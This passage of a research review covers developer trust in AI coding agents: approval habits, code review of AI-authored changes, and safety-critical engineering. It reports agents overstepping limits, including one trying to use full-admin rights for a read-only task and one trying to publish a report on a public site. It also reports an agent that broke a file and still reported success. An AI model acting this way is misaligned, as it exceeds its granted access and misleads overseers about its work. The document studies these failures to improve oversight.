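Heavy users may hear about more incidents and also approve more actions. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, but the adjustment is rough. Someone who runs several agents all day and someone who asks one agent a question each morning could both count as daily users. Careless approval may also lead to incidents, which those developers would then know about. Or developers who know the risks may rely on watching the agent and interrupting it, which the researchers suggest as a hypothesis to test. People who are frank about incidents may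 also be franker about their habits. The group who knew of no incidents had only 46 people, and the survey doesn't show that learning about an incident makes anyone less careful.

The study has other limits. Wu and colleagues recruited through LinkedIn, referrals and Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. They kept 203 of 583 submissions after removing incomplete, suspicious and very fast ones, which may have excluded some honest respondents. They also excluded developers who had given up on agents. Claude Code, which 79% of the respondents used, began switching many users to automatic checking of actions on 14 August 2026, so some respondents may have described a month in which approval worked in two different ways.

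### What experienced users do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on usage records, which show developers' behaviour directly rather than through survey answers. At the time, Claude Code users had to approve each action unless they changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (the stretches between the agent starting work and stopping), compared with 5% for new users.

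Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which experienced users stop checking every step and intervene when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but part of the increase in interruptions may come from the approval setting itself. A user who approves each action can stop the agent by refusing, whereas one who has turned on automatic approval has to interrupt it. Not all interruptions are supervision, since 17% happened because the agent was slow, hanging or excessive. Anthropic attributes the rise in automatic approval to a "steady accumulation of trust", but the records contain no measure of trust. The rise may also partly reflect dropout, since people who disliked the tool would have left before their 750th session.

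Repetition may be another reason developers stop checking. Anthropic reports that people use Claude Code for an average of 20 hours a week, and long sessions can involve dozens of permission requests. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, since most of the commands may be safe. But in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the company replaced one request partway through the session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

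The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer would. Anthropic was also making a case for its own automatic checker, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, the decline within sessions suggests that people can become less careful with each answer when they are asked more often. Developers seem to give more thought to plans, since they reject 39% of those that Claude Code presents for approval. Some of these rejections are probably just requests for a better plan, which is how Dhanorkar's interviewees used planning.

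### Bounded, observable and reversible

Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them give agents more autonomy. In 66% of the 175 answers, developers asked for more reliable work, but in 59% they asked for agents to be at least one of *bounded* (34%), *observable* (35%) or *reversible* (19%). Those three terms come from a respondent who would give agents broad freedom if it were hard for them to cause "a large, silent failure".

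These requests make sense because a developer can't be sure an agent will handle a new task well. In the Mayer model's terms, limits on an agent and ways to undo its work reduce the perceived risk, even if the agent's ability stays the same. Seeing what the agent did helps the developer decide how far to trust it next time.

A bounded agent can use only the access it needs. At Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information. Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control, and an automatic checker blocked it. A fixed rule that the agent may never grant administrator rights would also have blocked this, whether or not anyone was paying attention.

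An observable agent shows what it is doing and why. In another case at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, so Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, but the checker stopped this too. If the upload had gone through, a developer could have seen the problem in a preview or log that named the destination, but not in a summary that said only "report uploaded". Somebody still has to read the log, and only 20% of Wu's respondents said they logged or audited agents' actions.

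An agent can make some actions reversible by saving a copy first. For example, Git, the program most teams use to track changes to code, has a command that discards any work not yet saved to the project's history. If the agent copies this work before running the command, the developer can recover it. Other actions can't be undone, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic estimated that irreversible actions made up 0.8% of agents' actions through its public programming interface. A developer can change a leaked password but can't undo the disclosure of a customer's medical record, so developers have to set limits on irreversible actions before the agent acts.

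The Microsoft developers had asked for much the same a year earlier. *To Copilot and Beyond* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026) used responses from the same 860 people to identify 22 AI systems they wanted. They wanted each system to have clearly defined authority and only the access it needed, which would make it bounded. They also wanted to know where its output came from and how uncertain it was, which would make it more observable.

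Choudhuri and colleagues call this pattern "bounded delegation": developers want AI to take over the work around their craft but not the craft itself. They argue that better models alone are unlikely to move this boundary, because developers set limits even on tasks they thought AI could handle. But in their own later analysis of the 448 respondents, people with more AI experience accepted more autonomy from AI, and they acknowledge that the next model could shift the boundary again. A survey from July 2025 can't settle whether better models will move it, since many respondents had less than a year's experience working with an agent.

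## Trust in AI-written code at review

A developer who has spent an hour working with a coding agent knows what they asked for, which approaches failed and which tests the agent ran. A colleague who reviews the pull request may know none of this. The reviewer sees the changed code, some test results and a description the agent may have written, and has to decide whether the change is safe to merge.

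When a person wrote the code, the reviewer can ask them questions or consider how well they know that part of the project. An agent's past work is a weaker guide to the quality of its new code because its competence is uneven, and the person who prompted it may not understand what it wrote.

### What reviewers say they need

In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries about how they review code. Each answered matched questions about pull requests written by human developers and pull requests generated mainly by AI. Of the respondents, 78.2% had reviewed at least 10 AI-generated pull requests, and almost half had reviewed more than 40.

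Most respondents (64.9%) gave AI-authored pull requests lower initial trust, while 24.3% gave them the same trust and 10.9% gave them higher trust. The typical drop was one step on a scale from very low to very high. People who had reviewed more AI-authored code reported a slightly smaller drop, but the association was weak.

| Answer | Human-authored | AI-authored |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Initial trust is high or very high | 52.7% | 15.5% |
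| Enough to approve: I can reason through all the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Enough to approve: tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| If a doubt remains: block approval until it is resolved | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| If a doubt remains: ask for specific evidence | 44.7% | 28.7% |
| If a doubt remains: approve and record the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Would pause the review over unclear ownership | 14.6% | 29.3% |
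| Would pause the review over missing or weak tests | 47.7% | 46.9% |

Respondents were more likely to run or inspect tests when AI had written the code (65.0% versus 52.1%), but less likely to accept tests as sufficient reason to approve it. These answers are compatible because a reviewer can learn a lot from running a test and still doubt that it covers the right cases, especially if the agent also wrote the test.

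Reviewers reported using different kinds of checks on AI-authored code than on other code, but not more kinds. With AI-authored code, they were less likely to ask for clarification (50.0% against 70.9%) and more likely to rewrite part of the logic themselves to see whether it was right (20.5% against 11.1%).

These answers describe what respondents think they do. The two versions of each question appeared on the same page, always with the human one first, which may have encouraged respondents to look for a contrast. Respondents may also have pictured different kinds of change for the two versions, such as a small fix by a colleague and a large rewrite by an agent.

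### Who can vouch for the change

Rahman and colleagues interpret their results as a problem of *evidence ownership*, meaning that reviewers need to know who can back up the claims behind a change. Suppose a pull request comes with the claim that it retries failed payments safely, and its tests pass. The danger is that a payment went through but its confirmation was lost, so a retry would charge the customer twice. If the submitter can explain how the tests cover that case, the reviewer has something to question and rely on. If the claim appears only in the agent's description, the reviewer has to work it out alone.

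Some of the answers support this interpretation. For human-authored code, the most common basis for initial trust was the author's track record (77.9%). For AI-authored code, 57.5% of respondents considered the expertise of the person who wrote the prompt, while 32.3% considered the reputation of the AI tool. Respondents were about equally likely to ask for a named maintenance owner for both kinds of code, but about twice as likely to want a statement such as "I can explain and maintain this change" when AI had written the code (33.9% against 16.3%).

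Ownership is only part of the difficulty. Of the 158 respondents who explained why AI-authored code was harder to approve, 40.5% mentioned missing project context and 29.7% mentioned ownership, accountability or communication. A submitter who accepts full responsibility may still not know about, for example, an undocumented rule in the billing system. Missing tests were also a more common reason to pause than unclear ownership.

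An earlier study, *Accountability in Code Review* (Alami, Jensen and Ernst, 2025), helps explain why a person's word matters in review. The researchers interviewed 16 software engineers, who felt accountable for their code because of personal standards, professional integrity, pride in its quality and concern for their reputation. Four focus groups of five or six people then each spent an hour reviewing code together and another hour using a language model as the reviewer. When colleagues reviewed the code, responsibility for its quality spread from the author to the group. Using the language model disrupted this because, as the researchers put it, "one cannot be accountable to an LLM".

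AI was the reviewer in that study, so the study offers only indirect support for Rahman's claim about AI as the author. An important difference is that a person who submits an agent's code still has a reputation to lose. Whether they feel responsible for the code probably depends on what their team expects of them. That sense of responsibility could matter more as AI takes on both writing and reviewing. Almost all of the 100 developers surveyed in *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (Dorner, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) expected language models to become active participants in review within five years.

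### Changing only the label

In *The Effect of Complexity and Provenance on Code Review Decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) tested whether reviewers react to AI authorship itself by showing 385 participants the same code under different labels. Each participant reviewed a set of changes that included a proposed revision, a small edit offered in response to a reviewer's comment, and decided whether to accept the revision. The label attributed the revision to a human or to AI, and the code was either simple or complex.

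The label had no statistically supported effect on participants' decisions, but the code's complexity did. Participants accepted wrong revisions more often when the code was complex. A reviewer who is wary of AI may therefore still approve mistakes in code that is hard to follow, whether an AI or a colleague wrote it.

Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, also found that disclosing AI use made no detectable difference to ratings of the code or its author. In late 2025, 447 Microsoft engineers each reviewed four pieces of code, with accompanying text that said whether the author had used AI and whether they were a junior or a principal engineer. Reviewers rated identical code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure when the author was described as junior. Judging code by what one knows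 about its human author is therefore not always a sound alternative to judging it by an AI label.

Butler and colleagues did not check whether every participant had noticed the AI disclosure, although reviewers mentioned AI more often when it was present. They suggest that the disclosure did no harm because almost all of these engineers (97.8%) used AI to write code themselves. They cite a study at a large Chinese technology company in which reviewers rated engineers who used AI as 9% less competent. Reviewers who had not adopted AI accounted for the difference.

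Disclosure made a difference in a small laboratory experiment. In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 28 participants, mostly students, three Java projects containing faulty code from GitHub Copilot. They told half the participants where the code came from. Of the other 14, 11 never realised that AI had written it.

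The informed group fixed 57.7% of the bugs on average, compared with 44.6% in the other group, and reported putting in more effort. They also seemed to search through the code more, though that difference could be due to chance. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that the label helped by making people look harder, since it did not verify anything itself.

The experiment doesn't show whether the label improved participants' judgement or just made them more suspicious, because every project contained bugs and extra suspicion could only help. If half the code had been correct, the informed group might have wasted time on that half or rewritten it.

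### Why the results differ

Much of the conflict between the survey and the label experiments may arise because reviewers were judging different things. The survey asked about AI-authored pull requests in general, which may be larger, less well explained or less suited to the project than human-written ones. The label experiments removed those differences by holding the code constant.

A hypothetical example shows how both results could be right. Suppose 30% of large changes and 10% of small ones contain a serious fault, whoever wrote them. If 60% of AI-authored pull requests and 20% of human-authored ones are large, then 22% of AI-authored pull requests contain a serious fault, compared with 14% of human-authored ones. A reviewer would be right to trust AI-authored pull requests less at first, but once the reviewer knows a change's size, the AI label adds no information about its risk of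 a serious fault. Respondents' answers fit this explanation, since 57.7% said size affected their initial trust in AI-authored changes, compared with 45.0% for human-authored ones.

The studies also measured different behaviour. Tang's participants had up to 20 minutes per project to find and repair faults, so a warning could change how they used that time. Singh's participants decided whether to accept one edit. A label might lead people to check more carefully without changing many of their final decisions.

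Familiarity with AI is a less complete explanation. It may account for the difference between Microsoft and the Chinese company, but many of Rahman's respondents had plenty of experience reviewing AI-authored code and still reported lower trust. Using AI oneself may not affect trust in the same way as reviewing code from other people's agents.

Accountability could also matter. Butler's labels described a human author who had used AI, so somebody was still answerable for the code, whereas the survey asked about code generated mainly by AI. But this doesn't explain why Singh's participants treated revisions attributed to AI like those attributed to people. Reviewers may also intend to be stricter with AI than they are in practice.

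Rahman and colleagues propose an experiment that could help separate these explanations. Some reviewers would see only a label, while others would also get evidence about how the change fits the project. Researchers would measure how many defects each group found, how long each group took and whether each group approved the right changes.

### Reviewing in layers

If size and complexity cause much of the trouble, reviewers may need help deciding where to look. In *Trust-Calibrated Code Review*, Gullstrand Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) worked on this with JetBrains, which makes programming tools. In a workshop, 17 practitioners listed problems they had met when reviewing AI-generated changes that covered several files. When they voted on which groups of problems were most dangerous, 12 of the 17 votes went to trust. One complaint was that an agent presents all its code with the same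 confidence, so a reviewer may feel obliged to read every line equally closely.

Seven of the practitioners returned to design a better process, which has three levels. Suppose an agent has added discount codes to an online shop by changing ten files:

- At the *overview* level, the reviewer sees a diagram of the affected parts and a guided explanation of the change. The diagram shows that the agent has altered the tax calculation as well as the checkout page.
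- At the *file* level, the tool estimates risk from the project's history. Nobody has changed the tax file for two years, so the tool marks it as high risk. A second AI model, called the judge, also flags possible faults.
- At the *snippet* level, the tool divides the change into *chunks*, the smallest groups of edits that can go in together without breaking the program. The reviewer approves the new text for the confirmation email but sends back the tax calculation.

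The researchers define trust calibration as the ability to match review effort to the risk in each part of a change. This differs from Lee and See's definition, because a reviewer could trust the agent equally everywhere and still read the code that handles taxes more closely.

The risk signals could also mislead. A file may change every week because it keeps breaking, and a new file has no history. The judge is another language model, as opaque as the agent, so the researchers recommend using it to direct reviewers' attention rather than to give a final verdict. If it marks a faulty file as low-risk, the reviewer may check that file less closely than they would have without help.

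The team showed practitioners a video of a prototype and asked for their opinions. They received 97 responses but discarded 54 that appeared to come from AI. Of the remaining 43 respondents, 67% agreed that the tool would help them assess whether AI-generated changes were trustworthy, and 63% expected it to reduce the overall effort of review. About a third had taken part in the earlier workshops, and nobody used the tool for a real review. The results show that the idea appeals to practitioners, but the study did not test whether the tool helps them catch more faults.

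The design may also work less well for reviewers who did not prompt the agent themselves. The researchers assumed that the person reviewing an agent's code is often the one who prompted it and so already knows the purpose of the change. A colleague who comes to the pull request later would depend more on the overview, which includes an explanation written by AI.

### Who bears the cost

An agent can make code much easier to produce without making it easier to review. A submitter who has checked an agent's work might need five minutes to explain which requirement each test covers, while a reviewer might need half an hour to work that out from the code.

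In a companion paper, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), Rahman and colleagues call this transferred work *reviewability debt*. It builds up when a pull request arrives without a clear rationale, adequate checks or someone to maintain the code. Their respondents were willing to review AI-authored pull requests that were limited in scope and came with a rationale that fitted the project, evidence beyond the automated tests, and a responsive person who would maintain the code.

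The survey did not measure how long reviews took. In a study summarised in the companion paper, Zhong and colleagues analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of review with AI-generated code than with human-written code. This suggests extra work, although a round can take anywhere from a minute to several hours.

Reviewers may also have less time for other useful parts of the job. When respondents ranked eight review activities by time spent, running the code ranked higher for AI-authored changes, while writing feedback and considering the design ranked lower. New developers learn how a project works partly through feedback. Someone who submits an agent's code may learn little from it if they just paste the comments into the next prompt.

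Some open-source projects have responded with formal rules. Hora and Robbes, also cited in the companion paper, found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred projects on GitHub. Of those policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 74% required human involvement and 51% required disclosure. Disclosure alone gives the reviewer little help in the payment example, because the reviewer still has to work out what happens when a confirmation gets lost. Requiring submitters to be able to explain their changes would return some of that work to them.

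Stricter rules can also make it harder for outsiders to contribute. Afroz and colleagues studied 294 repositories and estimated that the merge rate for one-time contributors was 18.18% lower than it would have been without the pressure from AI-generated contributions. Respondents in the companion paper suggested a fairer way to judge newcomers, giving more weight to their participation in the current review than to the reputation on their profiles. A newcomer who used an agent could then earn a reviewer's trust by answering questions about the code.

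## Trust in safety-critical and hardware engineering

Engineers can often fix a faulty change to a website the same day, but a fault in a finished chip may mean manufacturing a new version, and a fault in a car's braking software can kill someone before anybody notices it. Much safety-critical and hardware work must also meet a formal standard, such as ISO 26262 for cars or DO-178C for aircraft. Engineers' own confidence in the code is not enough for this, because they have to show an assessor, who may never have used their tools, what the code should do and how they know it does it.

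### Automation before language models

People had to decide whether to trust automatically generated code long before language models. *Trusting Computers Through Trusting Humans* describes a project in which a program generated software for aeroplane flight systems from a high-level design. The project's quality process required people to understand and trust the code, which was hard to reconcile with letting a program write it.

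*Understanding is key* (Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, 2018) also found that understanding mattered, this time outside software development. In a safety-critical system in real use, people's understanding of the automation was the strongest dimension of their trust in it. Earlier laboratory experiments, by contrast, had consistently found that trust in automation depends most on its reliability and competence.

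In *Trust in Collaborative Automation in High Stakes Software Engineering Work*, Widder, Dabbish and colleagues (2021) studied NASA software engineers who worked with automation. They found that the engineers' trust was influenced by the tool's transparency, its usability, its social context and the organisation's processes. The first three have close counterparts in PICSE, but PICSE has no factor for the processes of the organisation that uses a tool. The study appeared a year before GitHub opened Copilot to the public, so it is evidence about high-stakes work rather than about current AI tools.

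### Chip designers and "trouble"

Organisational processes were central to what chip designers said about AI. For *Controlling Context*, Moss, Watkins and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 engineers, ten in hardware and seven in software, at a large company that designs and makes integrated circuits. The company was evidently Intel, where all the researchers worked, since one problem they counted was the tools' handling of "Intel-specific language". The engineers used internal chatbots, some of which could look up company documents.

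The researchers expected accuracy to be a main concern. Seven engineers gave opinions on it, but none saw it as a reason not to use the tools. They were more bothered by what the researchers call *trouble*. An engineer has trouble when they have to prompt the tool again, edit its output or turn to another tool, or when they can say how the output should have suited them better. The table shows the kinds of trouble the paper discusses most.

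| Trouble | Engineers reporting it | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misreading documents | 11 | Answering from the wrong cell of a table, or from a footnote |
| Generic answers | 9 | Listing general steps instead of solving the problem |
| Numerical operations | 6 | Failing to convert a number from one notation to another |
| Hallucination | 5 | Giving a plausible but invalid answer |
| Tone | 4 | Reporting bad news cheerfully |

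An answer from the wrong cell, a failed conversion and a hallucination would all ordinarily count as inaccurate. The researchers kept inaccuracy separate from trouble because they had designed the study around inaccuracy. "Inaccuracy" was also the most common label among the engineers' judgements of the tools, with 19 uses, so the engineers did notice wrong answers, but were not put off by them.

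Moss and colleagues attribute this to validation and verification, which take up more than half of the development effort in chip design. Engineers relied on these checks to catch mistakes from any source, including AI, so they did not need to trust the tools very much.

The engineers also kept the AI's contributions small enough to check. One found that a tool handled 10 to 20 lines of code well but could start "going off the rails a little bit" with 100. Another pasted in small functions so that each could be tested separately. Most thought it inappropriate to have AI generate a whole application, because their usual checks would no longer work properly. A coding agent that changes many files at once would therefore remove one of the conditions that made these engineers comfortable.

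Existing checks may also become less adequate as teams produce more code. Suppose a team writes 1,000 lines a week containing 20 errors, and its checks catch 95% of the errors, so one a week gets through. If AI triples the amount of code without changing the error rate, three errors a week get through even if the checks still catch 95%. They might catch a smaller share, since reviewers would have three times as much code to read.

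The sample probably made accuracy look less important than it is. Moss and colleagues chose hardware and software engineers who had generated more than 500,000 tokens (words or parts of words) with the tools in the previous 30 days. This requirement excluded anyone who had given up on AI because of its mistakes. The engineers were also experienced, and eight of the 17 were not confident that a novice would spot inaccurate output.

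### Ten years of support

Embedded software runs inside a device, such as a vehicle or an industrial controller, often with little memory and strict time limits. For *Agentic Pipelines in Embedded Software Engineering*, Sun and Staron (2026) held focus groups with ten senior experts from four companies, then asked them questions in a brainstorming session. The companies worked in communications, electronics, energy control and machinery. All ten were already involved in introducing generative AI.

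The study concerns three demands. *Determinism* means the same inputs produce the same behaviour, with the same timing. *Reliability* means the product keeps working as it should. *Traceability* means someone can follow a requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it.

One participant said that variation in language models' output made results harder to reproduce. Another did not know how to certify agentic systems "when models keep changing". The companies had to support some products for ten years or more, and a participant pointed out that they could store a ten-year-old compiler but not a language model. Many models run only on their vendors' servers, where the vendor can change or withdraw them.

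These concerns mix two kinds of determinism, that of the code and that of the model that writes it. Once a team has saved a function written by a model, the function can behave identically every time it runs, even if the model would write it differently tomorrow. The team can't repeat the writing, but nobody can repeat the work of a human programmer who left eight years ago either, and companies manage by keeping the code, the requirements and the test results.

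How much the lost model matters therefore depends on how the company uses it. If engineers review and test its code as they would a colleague's, they can defend the result without running the model again. If they rely on it like a compiler, without checking each output, they need evidence about the model itself, which a new version could invalidate. The focus groups favoured the first approach. One participant said a developer "cannot just take the code" and needs to rewrite it.

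Some teams also let the AI compile its code and correct the errors, which one participant said made it much better. However, compiling does not catch timing errors, such as code that stops a motor too late.

Sun and Staron list 14 challenges but often support a challenge with a remark from only one company. Some of the challenges concern adoption more than trust. For example, one participant said developers hesitated to try AI because it made them look less productive.

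### Traceability as a condition of trust

Engineers may need two kinds of record for AI-written code. The traditional kind connects a requirement, the code and its tests, which helps an assessor decide whether the code does its job. *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* describes another kind, which links an output to the inputs, model and process that produced it. This helps a team investigate a fault, for instance by finding everything else that the same version of a model wrote. One of Sun and Staron's participants wanted to store prompts and an identifier for each model, but had no process for doing so.

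The automotive supplier AUMOVIO already keeps the first kind of record. Comments in its code cite requirements by identifier, and the full text of each requirement is stored in a separate system. *Generation and Verification* (Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that must check that an engine's speed stays between 800 and 6,000 revolutions per minute. A reviewer can see from the comment which requirement to compare with the code, but the comment doesn't prove that the code is right. An AI tool could cite the correct requirement and still write a check that allows 8,000 revolutions per minute.

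Traceability supports trust only if somebody can test the links. In *Workflow-Level Design Principles for Trustworthy GenAI in Automotive System Engineering*, Cheng, Liao and colleagues (2026) used AI to compare two versions, each more than 100 pages long, of Automotive SPICE, an industry standard for assessing development processes. When they requested the whole comparison at once, the AI tended to miss many changes. They then had it work section by section and support each reported change with exact excerpts. An ordinary program could check parts of the answer, for example by searching the old version for a passage that the AI had listed as new.

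Even after the researchers combined the answers of three models, the system found only 79% of the matching sections. Omissions are especially dangerous here because a reviewer who sees only the matches can't tell that others are missing. The researchers also saw an agent pass its checks, then break the design file by changing some punctuation in its final edit, and still report success. Their system now keeps the last version that passed the checks and returns to it if the final one fails. They did not study whether any of this changed engineers' trust.

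### The AUMOVIO pilot

Zinovyeva and colleagues, who worked at AUMOVIO and Amazon Web Services, asked engineers about their experience. The researchers' assistant has three functions: *generate* writes code, *edit* changes it, and *verify* checks it against rules inspired by automotive standards. Many coding agents decide when to check their work, but developers using this assistant can also run *verify* on any code themselves, because the researchers think a model is poorly suited to judging whether its own output needs scrutiny.

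Nine volunteers used the assistant for two weeks on their normal production work, then completed a survey. They rated the experience 3.89 out of 5 on average, though four used the assistant daily and four only rarely. The researchers collected no usage records, so all the results are self-reported.

*Verify* was the most-used function, with four of the ten selections, but *generate* and *edit* received three each, and the researchers advise readers to consider only large gaps. Developers' use of *verify* on code that people had written is more informative, because it shows that they evidently found the function useful for more than supervising the AI.

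According to the paper, the developers did not fully trust the output. When asked how often the output conformed to the rules, one answered "always", five "most of the time", two "sometimes" and one "never". These are estimates of the assistant's reliability, though, and "most of the time" may well be accurate.

On 574 C functions, code by AUMOVIO's engineers broke an average of 2.45 coding rules per function, compared with 1.22 for the best AI configuration. This difference doesn't necessarily mean that the developers were too cautious, because the checker matches patterns in the text. Code scores better if it tests whether a piece of data exists before using it, but human engineers often leave out that test when another part of the program already guarantees that the data exists. Unnecessary tests take up memory and make timing harder to analyse. For C++, where the rules put more weight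 on the company's own conventions, human code had the fewest violations.

Zinovyeva and colleagues therefore do not regard the C scores as evidence that AI wrote better code. They also did not test whether the generated functions worked. Developers who raised their trust to match the scores could easily have overtrusted the assistant.

The same problem limits *verify*. Developers control when it runs, but the AI assistant receives the same rules when it writes the code and can satisfy them without making the code any safer. Passing *verify* is therefore weak evidence that the assistant's code is safe. The researchers say that production use also needs established checking tools and review by qualified engineers.

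### Stricter demands and new ones

Most of what safety-critical and hardware engineers wanted would be familiar to other developers. The table separates ordinary demands that become stricter in these settings from demands that depend on formal standards or long product lives.

| Demand | In most software work | In these settings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Check the code | Tests and review | The same, with far more effort and automated rule checks |
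| Keep changes small | Makes review easier | Keeps AI output within reach of existing checks |
| Fit the project | Follow the team's conventions | Also meet strict limits on timing and memory |
| Link code to requirements | Often informal | Part of the evidence for review and certification |
| Certify the software | Rarely necessary | Often necessary, with little guidance on AI-generated code |
| Reconstruct how the code came about | Rarely necessary | May be necessary ten years later |

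The first three rows are stricter versions of ordinary demands, and PICSE partly covers them through its validation and fit factors. It has no factor for any of the last three.

The chip designers' answers suggest that costly errors alone mainly make engineers' ordinary demands stricter. None of the types of problem that Moss and colleagues counted concerned certification, which the embedded experts discussed at length. The questions may explain some of this difference, since Sun and Staron asked directly about traceability and support in ten years' time, while Moss and colleagues set out to study accuracy.

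A more accurate model that followed a company's conventions would cause chip designers less trouble and might earn more trust from AUMOVIO's developers. But it would not by itself give an assessor the records needed to certify a product, or let a supplier rerun a model that its vendor had withdrawn.

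## How trust is measured, and disputes over the measures

The interviews behind PICSE identified factors in engineers' trust but could not show how much each one matters. Researchers who try to quantify trust have mostly used questionnaires, counts of accepted suggestions, or a single question in a large survey. These methods can produce very different results for the same developers.

### PICSE as a questionnaire

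Choudhuri, Trinkenreich and colleagues (2024), in *What Guides Our Choices?*, turned the 19 PICSE factors into 17 statements. They left out ownership because it applied to engineers who build AI models, and combined correctness and consistency into one statement about consistently accurate and appropriate output. Developers rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They could also answer "I'm not sure", which the researchers treated as a missing answer rather than a neutral one.

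GitHub and Microsoft sent the survey to team leads in February and March 2024, and the leads passed it on to their teams. The researchers received 343 responses and kept 238. Most of the people they removed had not finished the survey, had failed attention checks or had answered in a mechanical pattern. Of the 238 developers who remained, 154 worked at Microsoft and 84 at GitHub.

The researchers first tested whether developers' answers grouped into PICSE's five categories. If two statements reflect the same underlying view, developers who agree with one should tend to agree with the other. *Confirmatory factor analysis* compares the correlations that a proposed grouping predicts with those in the data. RMSEA, a common measure of the mismatch, should be below 0.06, but it was 0.104 for the PICSE categories.

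They then used *exploratory factor analysis*, which looks for groups in the answers without starting from a proposed grouping. This produced four new groups and left out seven items.

| New group | PICSE factors in it |
| --- | --- |
| System and output quality | Polished presentation, safe and secure practices, correctness and consistency (one item), performance, style matching |
| Functional value | Educational value, clear advantages |
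| Ease of use | Ease of installation and use, workflow integration |
| Goal maintenance | Goal matching |
| Dropped | Community, source reputation, autonomy, validation support, feedback loops, meeting expectations, transparent data practices |

The new grouping fit well (RMSEA = 0.048), but the researchers apparently tested it on the same 238 responses that had suggested it, which made a good fit likely. Answers from a different group of developers would be a harder test.

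The researchers dropped four items because they shared too little of their variation with the others, where the usual minimum is half. Validation support shared about 40%, while transparent data practices shared 49% and might have passed in a slightly different sample. Three other dropped items (community, source reputation and autonomy) did form a group, but it explained little of the variation and overlapped heavily with two other groups.

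The seven factors may still affect trust. For example, how easy developers find it to check a tool's output may have little to do with the tool's speed or polish, but still strongly affect whether they trust it. The researchers did not test the dropped items against trust, so the study can't settle the question.

Their own respondents' written answers about the challenges of using AI suggest that checking matters. Many described how much effort it took to verify the output. One said that AI "often gets things subtly wrong that look right", and another, who had to double-check most of what it provided, called trust the biggest challenge.

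### From ratings to trust and intended use

Choudhuri and colleagues measured trust with a scale called TXAI (Trust in eXplainable AI), which other researchers had already tested. They chose a four-item version over a six-item one to keep the survey short. They treated trust as an attitude, following a definition that goes back to Lee and See, and asked separately whether developers intended to use AI tools and how much they already used them.

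They then fitted a *structural equation model*, which estimates several connected relationships at once. In this model, the four groups of factors predict trust, trust and some personal characteristics predict intended use, and intended use predicts reported use. Each relationship has a coefficient. For example, a coefficient of 0.60 between quality and trust means that, among developers whose other ratings are the same, those who rate quality one standard deviation higher tend to have trust scores 0.60 standard deviations higher.

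System and output quality had by far the strongest association with trust, with a coefficient of 0.60. The coefficients for goal maintenance (0.24) and functional value (0.14) have overlapping plausible ranges, so the study does not establish which matters more. Ease of use had a coefficient of 0.02, which was not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that chat tools are already so easy to use that ease makes little difference. Ease of use may also matter mainly to beginners, and most respondents were already very familiar with AI tools. PICSE lists it among the factors that can affect trust before someone has used a tool much.

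Trust had the largest coefficient for intended use, at 0.49. Developers also had stronger intentions to use AI tools if they enjoyed technology for its own sake (0.23), were willing to take risks (0.20) or felt confident with computers compared with their peers (0.14). Years of experience in software engineering had no significant association with trust, intended use or reported use.

The model explained 68% of the variation in trust scores and 66% in intended use, but only 33% in reported use. The coefficients were 0.60 from perceived quality to trust, 0.49 from trust to intended use, and 0.57 from intended use to reported use. Their product is about 0.17, so a difference of one standard deviation in perceived quality goes with a difference of about 0.17 standard deviations in reported use. Even if the model is right, then, better output would change developers' opinion of a tool much more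 than how often they use it.

### Which improvements come first

In their later paper, Choudhuri and colleagues used the same survey to rank what toolmakers should improve. They compared each factor's *importance* (the estimated size of its effect on trust) with its *performance* (the average rating developers gave it on a scale from 0 to 100). Factors with high importance and low performance ranked first.

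System and output quality scored 54.32 for performance, or about 3.2 on the original five-point scale, just above neutral. Among individual items, goal maintenance had the highest priority, followed by accurate and appropriate output, style matching, presentation, safety and security, and performance, meaning here how well the tool runs.

Developers' comments help explain the first place. They described tools that lacked information about their team's design decisions, suggested approaches that did not work for the business, or answered a different question from the one they had asked. Some put a lot of effort into writing prompts to prevent these problems.

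However, the order depends partly on how the researchers grouped the items. They calculated each item's importance as a share of its group's effect. Five items share the 0.60 for system and output quality, so each would get about 0.12 if the shares were equal. Goal maintenance is the only item in its group, so it gets the full 0.24. Accuracy might have come first if it had also been in a group of its own.

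The ranking is also relative. The researchers compared each factor with the average for all of them, so some factor will always be below average however good the tools become. They had also dropped the survey item on checking before this stage, so support for checking could not appear on the list, even though developers complained about it in the same survey.

### What one survey cannot show

Each developer answered the survey once, so the data are *cross-sectional*, meaning they show how answers differ between people at one time. If developers who rate a tool's output highly also trust it more, good output may have increased their trust. But developers who already trust the tool may judge its output more generously, or check it less and so notice fewer mistakes. The tool may also suit some developers' work better, which would raise both ratings.

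Choudhuri and colleagues acknowledge that they found associations rather than causes. They also checked for a bias that can arise when all the answers come from one questionnaire and found no sign of a serious problem, but those checks can't show which way the influence runs. Researchers could test this by improving the output for a randomly chosen half of developers and seeing whether their trust rises more than the others'. The advice to toolmakers rests on the assumption that raising a factor's rating would raise trust.

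The survey did not measure how well the tools worked. Developers rated "system and output quality" themselves, so a developer who greatly overrated a poor tool and trusted it accordingly would still fit the model. The results may help a company predict which developers will trust its tool, but not whether that trust is justified.

### The case for using established models
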